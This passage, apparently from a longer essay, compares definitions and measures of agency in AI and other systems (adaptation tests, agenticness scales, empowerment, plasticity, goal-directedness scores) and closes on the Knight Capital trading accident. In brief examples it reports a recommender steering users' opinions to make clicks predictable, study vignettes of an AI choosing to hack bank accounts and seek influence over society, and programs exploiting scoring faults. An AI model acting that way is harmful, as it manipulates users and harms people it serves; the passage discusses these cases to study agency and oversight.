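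One way to keep the distinction between a dam and a person is to measure how fast adaptation happens. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom had worked on *Discovering Agents*, suggest this in a later post on agency and causation. They contrast a human who notices the cold and puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur. By this measure, a thermostat and its designers adapt over the months or years it takes to develop a product, while a person working the switch by hand adapts in minutes.

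The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. Someone who studied the heater and the room but overlooked the person at the switch would conclude that the heater was adapting. The adaptation test therefore also depends on human choices, so critics should be careful about rejecting Soltanzadeh's account for making agency depend on a human point of view. Once people have chosen the variables, though, the experiment determines the answer.

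None of these choices involves the size of the effects. The experimenter doesn't record how far the temperature moves or how many people live in the building. An outcome does have to matter enough to the system itself to shape its behaviour, but it can be as small as a crumb of cheese that a mouse wants.

### Influence that a system aims at

The adaptation test also distinguishes influence a system is trying to have from influence it has without trying. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends content, which may push people towards extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. An earlier proposal tried to prevent this by rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks.

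Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not work if developers build the model from past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would make different predictions, and the program would learn to recommend different things. Because the program's behaviour depends on how people's opinions respond, it is influencing those opinions in a goal-directed way.

This gives Chan and colleagues a better basis for saying that a program gains agency when it learns to shift its users' interests. The adaptation test supports that conclusion whether the program has fifty users or fifty million.

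### Grading agency without grading effects

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer, but others have built scales on it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as having "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. The thermostat does not qualify because its behaviour is fixed and it has no model of how rooms warm up, though its designers may have had one.

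Miehling and colleagues at IBM grade how sophisticated a system is on each condition for agency. They rate a self-driving car and a robotic gripper equally on the first two conditions, since both track their surroundings and model what their movements will do. They rate the gripper higher on adaptation because it changes how it grasps after successes and failures, while the car adjusts its driving to its circumstances. On this scale, the gripper has more agency than the car, even though the car could kill a pedestrian. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would include the car's power over traffic in its agency profile.

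The two accounts treat trained models differently, although one grew out of the other. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy is generally not an agent once training has fixed it. Miehling and colleagues say that language models adapt in a basic way, because the models adjust their answers to the conversation so far even though their parameters stay the same.

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper of 2023, offer a scale aimed more at practice. They use "agenticness" for how well a system can reach difficult goals in complicated surroundings, adjusting as it goes and with little human oversight, and divide it into four factors:

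- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a human and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
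- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff can handle a request that nobody has made before, while automated service systems that follow rules usually cannot.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention. A car that can drive itself in some circumstances has more of it than one that needs a driver throughout.

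None of the four components of agenticness measures the size of a system's effects. A system that plays every board game expertly is more agentic than a chess program, although neither changes anything beyond a board. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is not tied to physical form, and that many digital systems have more of it than most robots. They accept that independent execution can bring greater risks and opportunities when it has physical consequences, as in a driverless car. But they think this makes the car's agenticness more important, not greater.

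A system's impact may still affect its score indirectly. Shavit and colleagues treat the involvement of many stakeholders as one sign of a complex environment, and a system that works among many stakeholders will often affect many people. But the system is scored on coping with that complexity, so affecting a million people in the same simple way would not raise its score.

### Two kinds of scale

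Among earlier accounts of agency, Kenton and colleagues list one from 2020 in which Ngo describes a goal-directed system as having self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. By "scale", Ngo means that a system's choices take into account effects that are far away or far in the future. The criterion therefore concerns what the system considers when it chooses, rather than the size of the impact it then has, even though the word "scale" seems to refer to magnitude.

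Scale, in Ngo's sense, and impact can each occur without the other. A mosquito that carries malaria into a village may change the village's history, but it has no scale because it takes account of nothing beyond its next meal. A program on an isolated computer that compares plans for the next two centuries has scale even if it never carries one out. Scale may well lead to impact, since a capable system that cares about distant outcomes has more reason to try to change them, but that makes scale a possible cause of impact, not a measure of it.

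Some researchers who emphasise adaptation still include influence in their account of agency. MacDermott and colleagues list it among eight dimensions of agency. They say that it varies with a system's reach, so a language model has more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do, which is magnitude in the ordinary sense. Still, they call adaptation the most important feature of goal-directed agents, and four of their eight dimensions are aspects of it: its speed, its effectiveness, the range of changes in the world that the system can handle, and the range of goals. They include influence on the grounds that an agent's behaviour must have consequences "in order to be relevant". This is a stronger reason for caring about an agent with influence than for thinking that influence makes it more of an agent.

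### Harm by definition

Critics first argue that counting impact as part of agency makes it hard to study whether more agentic systems do more harm, which is one of the main questions people have about agency.

Including impact in a measure of agency can make agency look dangerous even when goal-directedness has nothing to do with damage. Suppose researchers score many systems for goal-directedness and for impact, add the two scores to measure agency, and compare the totals with the damage each system has done. If damage is proportional to impact, and the two scores are independent and equally spread out, the correlation between the total and the damage will be 1/√2, or about 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the total combines four such scores and only one of them is impact, the correlation is still 1/√4 = 0.5. In both cases, the correlation arises only because systems with larger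 effects do more damage.

Shavit and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the size of effects out of their four factors of agenticness. They call agenticness an "impact multiplier", meaning that as AI systems become more agentic, AI's effects on society are likely to come sooner, happen more often and be more pronounced. This prediction could turn out to be false, whereas it would be partly true by definition if size were a fifth factor.

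Those who would include impact can reply that it covers benefits too. A program that schedules vaccinations for a whole country has a large impact and may do hardly any harm, so a definition that includes impact leaves open whether agency and harm go together. This is right, but a system that can change very little cannot do great harm, and any scale of agency that includes impact will tend to put it near the bottom just because its impact is small.

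Those who count only directness have a better reply. A system can act without human approval and still do something trivial, so whether taking people out of the process leads to more harm is a real question, and the answer is not obvious. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions quickly are less able to consider each one properly, and that approval may become a "rubber stamp". Where that happens, a system that needs approval might do as much damage as one that doesn't.

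The argument is therefore a strong objection to including magnitude in a single score for agency. It is a weak objection to including directness, and also to using a profile of separate scores, which lets researchers compare damage with goal-directedness alone.

### What a total conceals

A single score also causes trouble for overseers, because very different systems can get the same total. A controller that opens and closes the sluices of a large reservoir by fixed rules might score 0 for adaptation and 5 for impact. A program that keeps learning new board games might score 5 for adaptation and 0 for impact, which also adds up to 5.

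The reservoir controller and the game program need different safeguards. The controller's engineers should test its rules against every flood they can think of, physically limit how far the sluices can open, and give the staff a manual override. The test results stay valid as long as the rules and the reservoir stay the same. The game program needs no override to protect a valley, but its developers have to keep testing it because further learning may change how it behaves. They should also watch for unintended ways of winning, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring.

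Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If adaptation counts double, the game program's total rises to 10 and the controller's stays at 5. But a system with 2 for adaptation and 1 for impact now also totals 5, even though it adapts, unlike the controller, and has less impact. Multiplying the scores is worse, since the controller and the game program both get 0, the same as a system that neither adapts nor affects anything.

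Defenders answer that nobody has to add up the scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep theirs separate, as does Dung. So do Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, which uses four factors very similar to those of Shavit and colleagues. They compare ChatGPT with a program that divides images into regions by drawing each system as a shape on a radar chart, with one axis for each factor.

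Flehmig and colleagues also show why separate scores are useful. They ask what makes an agentic system unreliable in operation, for example when it watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. They conclude that environmental complexity and adaptability directly affect reliability. A single total would have hidden those two scores. Goal complexity matters mainly before deployment, when developers establish which tasks the system can do, and autonomy raises the separate concern that the system's methods may conflict with human values.

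Readers may still infer a total from separate scores, however. On a radar chart, they may take the larger shape to be the more agentic system, although the area depends on the order of the axes. With four axes, scores of 5, 5, 0 and 0 enclose an area of 12.5 if the two fives are on neighbouring axes, and no area if they are on opposite ones. People also still give single verdicts in words. Flehmig and colleagues themselves say that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic.

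This argument applies to any total score, including one that leaves impact out. Adding adaptability to independent execution, for example, would also hide differences that matter. Impact has its own column in a profile, so a critic who wants to remove it from there needs another reason, such as that impact describes a system's surroundings more than the system.

### Dams, viruses and dice

Critics also object that defining agency by impact would count things that are not agents. Once built, a large dam changes a valley for a century without further human action. A respiratory virus can kill millions. If impact were enough to make something an agent, and a larger impact made it more of one, the dam and the virus would have more agency than most people.

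Dung excludes the dam by requiring that an agent be goal-directed, but this is a large concession, because goal-directedness alone then determines what is an agent, and impact is used only to rank agents against each other. Neither the dam example nor the dam's exclusion establishes whether impact is relevant to that ranking.

Soltanzadeh, by contrast, accepts that a die can be an agent when someone uses it to make a decision, so the example doesn't refute him. But he then needs another word for what the person has and the die lacks, which most people would call "agency". The adaptation test has drawn a similar complaint. A reader discussing the work of Kenton and colleagues on the forum LessWrong thought "consequentialist" would be a better term than "agent", because most people already have their own idea of what an agent is.

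Viruses are also a problem for the critics. Although a single virus particle does not change how it behaves when the cells around it change, a lineage of viruses does, because variants that can enter the altered cells leave more copies of themselves. MacDermott and colleagues accept evolution as one form of adaptation, following Dennett, who ranks it below learning from experience, planning, and learning from others. Someone who bases agency on adaptation can exclude the dam (without its engineers) and the die, but may have to accept the viral lineage as a slow and simple agent. Each side therefore counts some things as agents that most people would not.

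### Whether people see agency in bad outcomes

Those who want impact in the definition appeal partly to how people already use the word "agency", so it matters what leads people to see agency. Psychologists have found that bad outcomes lead people to see it, even when good outcomes are just as likely.

Carey Morewedge reported four experiments in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). Two used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants judged whether their partner was a human or a computer, and they more often thought it was a human after an unusually unfavourable offer than after an unusually favourable one. This held even when a human partner would have had no money to gain from a mean offer.

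In the other two experiments, participants watched the outcomes of gambles that an impartial person might have influenced. They were more likely to infer that this person had interfered when the gamble was lost than when it was won, although they knew both outcomes were equally probable. Morewedge offers an everyday parallel in Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*. He says nobody credits the ghost of the baseball player Ted Williams with Boston's World Series victories in 2004 and 2007, because people attribute those to the players' skill.

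The bias seems to start early. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, tested six-month-old babies in two experiments with a mechanical claw. The babies treated the claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome but not when it caused a good one. Hamlin and Baron report that control experiments suggested the babies were responding to the badness of the outcome and not to a physical feature of what they saw.

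These findings weaken the appeal to usage. If a definition followed people's first impressions, a machine that wrecked a power station would have more agency than one that saved it, even if the effects were equally large. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not intend this, since their efficacy score covers good and bad effects alike. But the experiments compared good outcomes with bad ones rather than large with small, so they don't show whether people also see more agency behind larger effects. And Morewedge's participants judged whether an agent was present, not how much agency it had.

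### Same harm, different autonomy

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports more recent experiments that concern AI directly. People in Britain and the United States read short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Carro and Lagnado adopted Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent but varied only autonomy, intending to hold efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen the result. They did not rate agency itself, so the results bear on it only indirectly.

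In a first study with 50 participants, a user told the AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average of 80.4 for causing the loss and the user 42.2. The second study compared three versions of the story. In the low-agency version the user also ordered the hacking, the medium version repeated the original story, and in the high-agency version the AI chose both the goal and the means. The average ratings were:

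| AI's agency in the story | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The AI hacks the accounts in all three versions, but people saw it as a greater cause when it had chosen the method itself. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The second comparison doesn't test autonomy alone, because in the high-agency version the AI wants money to gain influence over society, which arguably makes its goal more complex too. The reported group sizes of 54, 56 and 52 add up to three more than the 159 people recruited, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

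Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the AI ordered the hacking, participants rated the human's causality at about 83 and the AI's at about 57. When the AI asked only for money and the human decided to hack, the human scored over 90 and the AI under 30. A human who carried out an order to hack scored about 20 points higher than an AI that carried out the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

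In a fourth study, the story also included the company that had developed the AI. Participants judged the developer highly causal even though it was further from the theft than the AI, so being close to the harm was not necessary for a high rating either. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but hardly affected ratings of the AI.

The last study gives some support to counting directness. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool at 78.4 for causality and the language model at 68.7, a significant difference. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 56.7 and 51.8, and the difference was no longer significant. Participants gave more weight to the part that acted on the accounts, but they rated both parts much higher when the AI had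 chosen the crime.

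## The view that some influence is needed but its size does not count

On this view, a system needs some influence on its surroundings to be an agent, but more influence does not make it more of an agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) suggest that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its observations can influence its actions and its actions can influence its later observations. They call the first kind of influence plasticity and the second empowerment. Both have to be above zero, but neither has to be large. They describe this definition as a speculation and leave a full defence to later work.

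This view leaves magnitude out only if its measures of influence do not vary with magnitude. Empowerment is the oldest of these measures, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using it to measure a system's control over its environment.

### Influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* in 2005. They wanted a general-purpose goal that could guide an animal or a robot with no particular task, and were not trying to define agency. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. They advised that such an animal or robot should keep its options open, other things being equal.

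They treat the path from a system's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The system sends a signal by acting and receives it by sensing what has changed. Empowerment is the most information that this channel can carry:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later sensor state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. The mutual information, I(A; S), is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the sensor state. It equals H(S) − H(S|A), the uncertainty before learning the action minus the uncertainty after. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

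The empowerment a switch gives its operator can be calculated without knowing what the switch controls. Suppose the switch has two positions, and the operator chooses each half the time and can see the result. If the switch always works, an observer who doesn't know its position has 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, and one who does know has none, so the operator has 1 bit of empowerment. If the switch does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time, knowing its position still leaves −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits.

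| What the system can do | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Turn a lamp on or off reliably | 1 bit |
| Turn a national power grid on or off reliably | 1 bit |
| Turn the grid on or off with a 10% error rate | about 0.53 bits |
| Turn the grid on or off with a 50% error rate | 0 bits |
| Choose among eight distinguishable moves in a game | 3 bits |

The last row follows from a simpler rule. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the system can reach. A board-game player with eight moves that lead to eight distinguishable results therefore has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only choose whether to black out a country has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

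Actions that lead to the same result count as one. In a standard example, a simulated creature on a grid can step north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. In open space, one step gives it five possible positions, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. It can combine two steps in 25 ways, but many of these end on the same square, so it can reach only 13 squares, or about 3.7 bits.

Because empowerment is a maximum over p(a), it measures possible influence. An operator who leaves the grid on 99% of the time passes only about 0.08 bits through a reliable switch, but still has 1 bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what a system could do, whether or not it ever does so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also judge impact in advance, so the measure fits their account in this respect.

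### Variety and magnitude

Empowerment also leaves out any effect that the system cannot sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire. A neurosurgeon might see the neuron fire, but if the person never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ignore how much influence a system appears to have from a "god's eye view". If the grid operator could not learn whether the power was on, the operator's empowerment would be zero, even though the switch would still black out the country.

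One experiment by Klyubin and colleagues shows how the sensor limits empowerment. They simulated a creature on a grid with a signal source at the centre and gave it a sensor with 16 states, which roughly indicated the direction of the source. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the set of moves that would give the creature the most empowerment over four steps. With jumps of up to four squares in each direction, it reached 4 bits from three of six starting places, but only 2.8 bits from the three furthest out, where it could not travel far enough to change the direction of the source much. With longer jumps, it reached 4 bits from all six. Even greater reach would not have raised the figure further, because 16 sensor states can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

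Empowerment increases with the variety of outcomes a system can bring about, and more varied outcomes are only sometimes more important. It tends to rise with scale because large systems often have more parts to vary. An operator who could switch a hundred regions on and off separately, and see the result in each, would have 100 bits of empowerment, but so would someone who could turn each of a hundred dots on a screen black or white.

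In their post on agency and causation, MacDermott and colleagues say that a language model's influence grows with its audience, and they list channel capacity among the possible measures of influence. But channel capacity need not grow with the audience. It would grow if the model could bring about a different outcome for each user. If the model could only send everyone the same message, and all users reacted alike, it would have no more capacity with a million users than with one.

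Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's use of empowerment therefore accounts for magnitude less than it seems to. They put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, where constrained control is below 0.33 and comprehensive control starts at 0.67. The original measure is in bits and can exceed 1, so an assessor would first have to convert it, perhaps by dividing by the largest value the sensor allows. A reliable switch would then score 1, which counts as comprehensive control, whether it operated a lamp or a power grid. If empowerment is the measure of control, magnitude can enter only through the weight their efficacy matrix gives to different environments. A lamp and a power grid are both physical, so both switches would reach the top level, E.5.

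They would surely reject that result for the lamp. Their descriptions of the levels of control refer to how extensive and lasting the changes are, so an assessor who followed those descriptions would consider magnitude, but would judge it separately from empowerment.

### Influence in both directions

Klyubin and colleagues' calculation assumes that the system fixes all its actions in advance. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes this as an open-loop requirement and credits later work by Capdepuy with adding feedback, so that what the system senses can affect what it does next. Abel and colleagues build on Capdepuy's version, which lets them measure influence in both directions with the same mathematics. The 2026 paper adopts their definitions of influence in each direction.

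To measure plasticity, they add up, step by step, how much a system's observations reveal about its next action beyond what its earlier actions already revealed. If O stands for observations and A for actions, this is the directed information

I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

and plasticity is its largest value over the environments under consideration. A machine that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, and so does one whose actions depend only on how much time has passed.

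Despite its name, plasticity in this sense requires a system to respond to what it observes but does not require it to adapt. If a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and a thermostat always signals "on" when the room is cold and "off" when it is warm, a single reading passes 1 bit from observation to action. The thermostat also has empowerment if its heater changes the temperature it later senses. It would then be an agent by Abel and colleagues' condition, even though its rule never changes and it fails the adaptation test.

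Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures how much observations influence the system's choice of policy, rather than its actions. This comes closer to measuring adaptation. An ordinary thermostat would score zero because it has only one policy, while a person who adjusted to a rewired heater would score above zero.

Their central result is that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. They illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, who observe each other's actions. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets and so has more empowerment, which also gives the opponent more to respond to. Both quantities depend here on the number of possible bets. If each chip were worth a thousand pounds instead of a penny, Alice and Bob could make the same bets with the same stacks, so their plasticity and empowerment would not change.

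Abel and colleagues also prove that a system cannot maximise both empowerment and plasticity at once. When both are measured over the same period, their sum has an upper limit set by the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. A system whose empowerment reaches that limit has zero plasticity. Someone who types random letters and watches them appear on a screen comes close to this extreme, because the typing fully determines what appears and nothing on the screen affects the typing.

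Grading agency by empowerment is difficult to reconcile with Abel and colleagues' condition that what an agent observes must affect what it does. At the limit, a system with as much influence as possible over what it observes would not be an agent, because nothing it observed would affect its actions. The condition also excludes Dung's randomly moving robot, without any reference to goals. However, a system's influence over its surroundings conflicts with their influence over it only within the same period, and a system can alternate between learning from its surroundings and controlling them.

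The condition also has the awkward consequence that a chess program facing a perfectly predictable opponent would not be an agent in that environment, however well it played. Plasticity is zero in any fully deterministic environment, because a system that knows its own past actions can learn nothing more from what follows. Abel and colleagues suggest that a measure based on a system's limited memory would avoid this problem, since an environment can look unpredictable to a system that has forgotten part of its history.

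### Goals without stakes

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which, unlike empowerment and plasticity, shows whether a system is trying to achieve anything. Like Dung, they follow Dennett in attributing goals to a system where this helps people predict its behaviour, and MEG measures how much attributing goals helps.

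The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a possible goal and write it as a utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is.
2. For every average level of utility that the system could achieve, from the worst to the best, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This gives a set of models of a system pursuing the goal with more or less skill, without assuming anything else about it.
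3. Find the model that best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract how well one could predict it by treating all its options as equally likely.

For a single decision with n options, the formula is

MEG(π) = max over q of E_π[log q(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where π is the system's actual policy, q is one of the models from step 2, d is the decision and s is what the system observes before making it. E_π is the average over what the system does. For a series of decisions, the terms are added together.

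MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model also gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese, so its average score is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 scores log₂ 0.5 = −1. The difference is about 0.28 bits, which they give as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. The difference would be 1 bit for a mouse that always went towards the cheese and zero for one that chose at random.

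MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, does not change MEG, so making the cheese a million times more valuable would not change the score. The set of models in step 2 would also stay the same, since the most random way to get the cheese 80% of the time does not depend on the cheese's value.

They designed the measure to have this property. A simpler method would have put the utility function into a standard formula for approximately rational behaviour. That formula predicts more consistent choices when more is at stake, so doubling the value of the cheese would have improved its prediction score from −0.13 to −0.018 and made the mouse seem more goal-directed, even though its behaviour had not changed. They regarded this as a fault because the units of a utility function are arbitrary.

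MEG grades how well a goal explains behaviour, but it also requires the system to have some influence. If a glass wall kept the mouse from the cheese whichever way it went, every policy would achieve the same utility. The only model left in step 2 would then be the most random policy, which predicts no better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything its decisions cannot affect.

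The size of the decision problem does affect the score. The highest possible MEG is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options in each, so a system that makes a hundred choices among eight options can reach 300 bits. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a longer or more varied series of choices gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. A program that plays a long board game could score far higher than a device that decides once whether to launch a missile.

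The difficulty of the task also affects the score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored the best policies for reaching a goal on a small grid while avoiding a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew the traveller off course. The score was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. They attribute the overall fall to the task becoming easier, since more policies do well at an easier task and success is then weaker evidence that a system was aiming for the goal.

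### A fixed rule can have a goal

A well-designed controller can get the highest possible MEG score without being able to adapt. Suppose an air-conditioning controller follows a fixed rule set by its engineers, heating when the room is too cold and cooling when it is too hot. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable from the goal of keeping the room comfortable. If the two conditions are equally common, it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

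If someone then crossed the pipes so that each command had the opposite effect, the controller would fail the adaptation test, as the thermostat did, and would make the room worse every time. MEG would still be 1 bit, because MacDermott and colleagues consider a policy that reliably does the worst thing as goal-directed as one that reliably does the best. They mention that one could give such a policy a negative score instead, but leave this out for simplicity.

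Calling a system non-adaptive therefore does not settle whether it has a goal. MEG measures how well a goal explains the system's behaviour in the conditions under study, while the adaptation test concerns what the system would do if those conditions changed. Someone might reply that the comfortable room was only the engineers' goal, and that the crossed pipes exposed this. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the weakness behind this reply, which is that MEG does not extend reliably to new conditions, and call it MEG's main drawback compared with the adaptation test. They suggest that measuring MEG after deliberate changes to the environment might help.

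They also criticise the adaptation test because it depends on which variables the experimenter labels as mechanisms, and the definition gives no rule for choosing them. They show that essentially the same model of a mouse and cheese contains an agent if some variables are labelled as mechanisms and no agent if none are. MEG doesn't need these labels, and it gives a degree instead of a yes or no. But it has a similar weakness, because its result depends on which outcomes the investigator thinks to include.

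### Behaviour that its effects explain

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed a definition that also rests on prediction but compares a goal with other kinds of explanation. He counts a description as good if it is unusually accurate for its complexity, as "spherical" is for the shape of the Earth. A system has agency to the degree that good descriptions of it predict its behaviour from its high-level effects on the world around it.

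By this definition, very simple systems cannot have much agency. The rule "it heats when the room is cold and cools when it is hot" predicts the air-conditioning controller perfectly and is about as short as "it keeps the room comfortable", so mentioning the effect adds almost nothing. A description of a strong chess program's code would be very long, whereas "it will find a way to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The controller gets the maximum score on MEG, where the alternative is random guessing, but a low score here, where the alternative is a simple mechanical rule.

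Cotton-Barratt notices that his definition also picks out powerful agents. Giving someone an army would increase their agency, and he is unsure whether he wants this result. Whether the definition has this result depends largely on what it means by "high-level" effects. Winning a chess game is a high-level effect compared with moving a pawn, but it changes little in the world. Magnitude need not count if "high-level" refers only to how broadly an effect is described, but if it means effects on a whole country, a general's agency does depend on the army.

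He suggests defining power separately, as the degree to which something has large effects on the systems that contain it. The general would then gain power when given the army, and agency could be defined mainly by how well the general's aims explain the general's actions.

### Where to put the threshold

Critics of the intermediate view can object that any threshold is arbitrary. If an agent needed at least 1 bit of empowerment, someone with a reliable switch would qualify and someone whose switch failed once in ten times would not, even though both might use their switches for the same reasons. There is no mathematical reason to choose 1 bit over half a bit. Setting the threshold just above zero avoids choosing a number, but almost everything would then qualify. A switch with a 49.9% error rate gives its user about three millionths of a bit, which would be hard to distinguish from zero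 in any practical experiment.

A defender can answer that having no influence is a special case. If a system has no influence, none of its choices can serve any goal, so its MEG is zero. Salge and colleagues even treat the loss of all empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death. A category can also reasonably set only a minimum, as the lamp example showed.

This view is reasonable but incomplete, because whether a system's influence is zero depends on which effects one considers. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden. Under Klyubin and colleagues' definition, whether influence is zero also depends on what the system can sense. The threshold therefore has to be relative to a stated set of actions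 and outcomes, and a system can be an agent with respect to one set but not another.

A more practical objection from those who count impact is that a measure may be of little use for preventing disasters if it gives a lamp switch and a power-grid switch the same score. An inspector who ranked systems by empowerment or MEG could spend far more time on a board-game program than on a missile launcher.

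MacDermott and colleagues intend MEG to help with evaluating dangerous capabilities, because many worries about AI concern systems that pursue goals. An investigator can account for the stakes by choosing which goal to test. For example, one could measure how well a program's behaviour fits the goal of cutting off a city's electricity, rather than how goal-directed the program is in general. A high score would be alarming because of the goal, even though the score would not depend on how many people lived in the city.

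That defence works only if somebody has already thought of the dangerous outcome, and a low score may just mean that the investigator tested the wrong goal. It also leaves out accidents, since a system can black out a city without aiming to. Calculating MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect it may be computationally intractable for large problems.

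## Trading algorithms that move markets by fixed rules

Trading algorithms are a good test of these accounts because a very simple rule can have very large effects. US regulators have investigated in detail two cases involving programs that followed fixed rules. In 2010 a program that sold stock-index futures helped set off a crash, and in 2012 a fault in an order-routing program cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million.

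### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders from the rest of Knight's system, split them into smaller orders where necessary, and sent these to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

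The fault began with an old function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, where the counter could no longer stop Power Peg. Knight didn't retest the function because it was no longer in use.

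In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. The firm wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, involving over 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

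Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

### A stopping rule with nothing to count

The accident resembles the adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues propose. After Knight moved the counter, trading shares no longer brought Power Peg closer to stopping. A person filling the orders by hand would eventually have noticed that they were complete, but Power Peg kept following the same rule, as the thermostat does when someone rewires the heater.

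However, the test requires changing the system's surroundings without changing its rule. If the counter was part of Power Peg's surroundings, Knight's programmers made that kind of change, and Power Peg failed to adapt. If the counter was part of Power Peg, they changed the rule itself, and the new rule ran as written on 1 August, so the accident doesn't show whether Power Peg could adapt.

Power Peg would have failed the test even with a working counter, because it never had the ability to adapt. If an exchange had started treating Power Peg's buy orders as sell orders, the program would have counted the trades as usual and stopped at the right number, having done the opposite of what the customer wanted. The counter only made the program respond to its own trades, and moving it took that away.

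The fault matters more if an agent must have some influence over what it later senses, as Franklin and Graesser's definition and Abel and colleagues' both require. While the counter worked, each trade changed a number that Power Peg then used. Without the counter, the program's trades could affect its later input only in other ways, such as by changing how many shares were on offer. Power Peg was therefore less clearly an agent by these definitions when it moved the prices of dozens of stocks.

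### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

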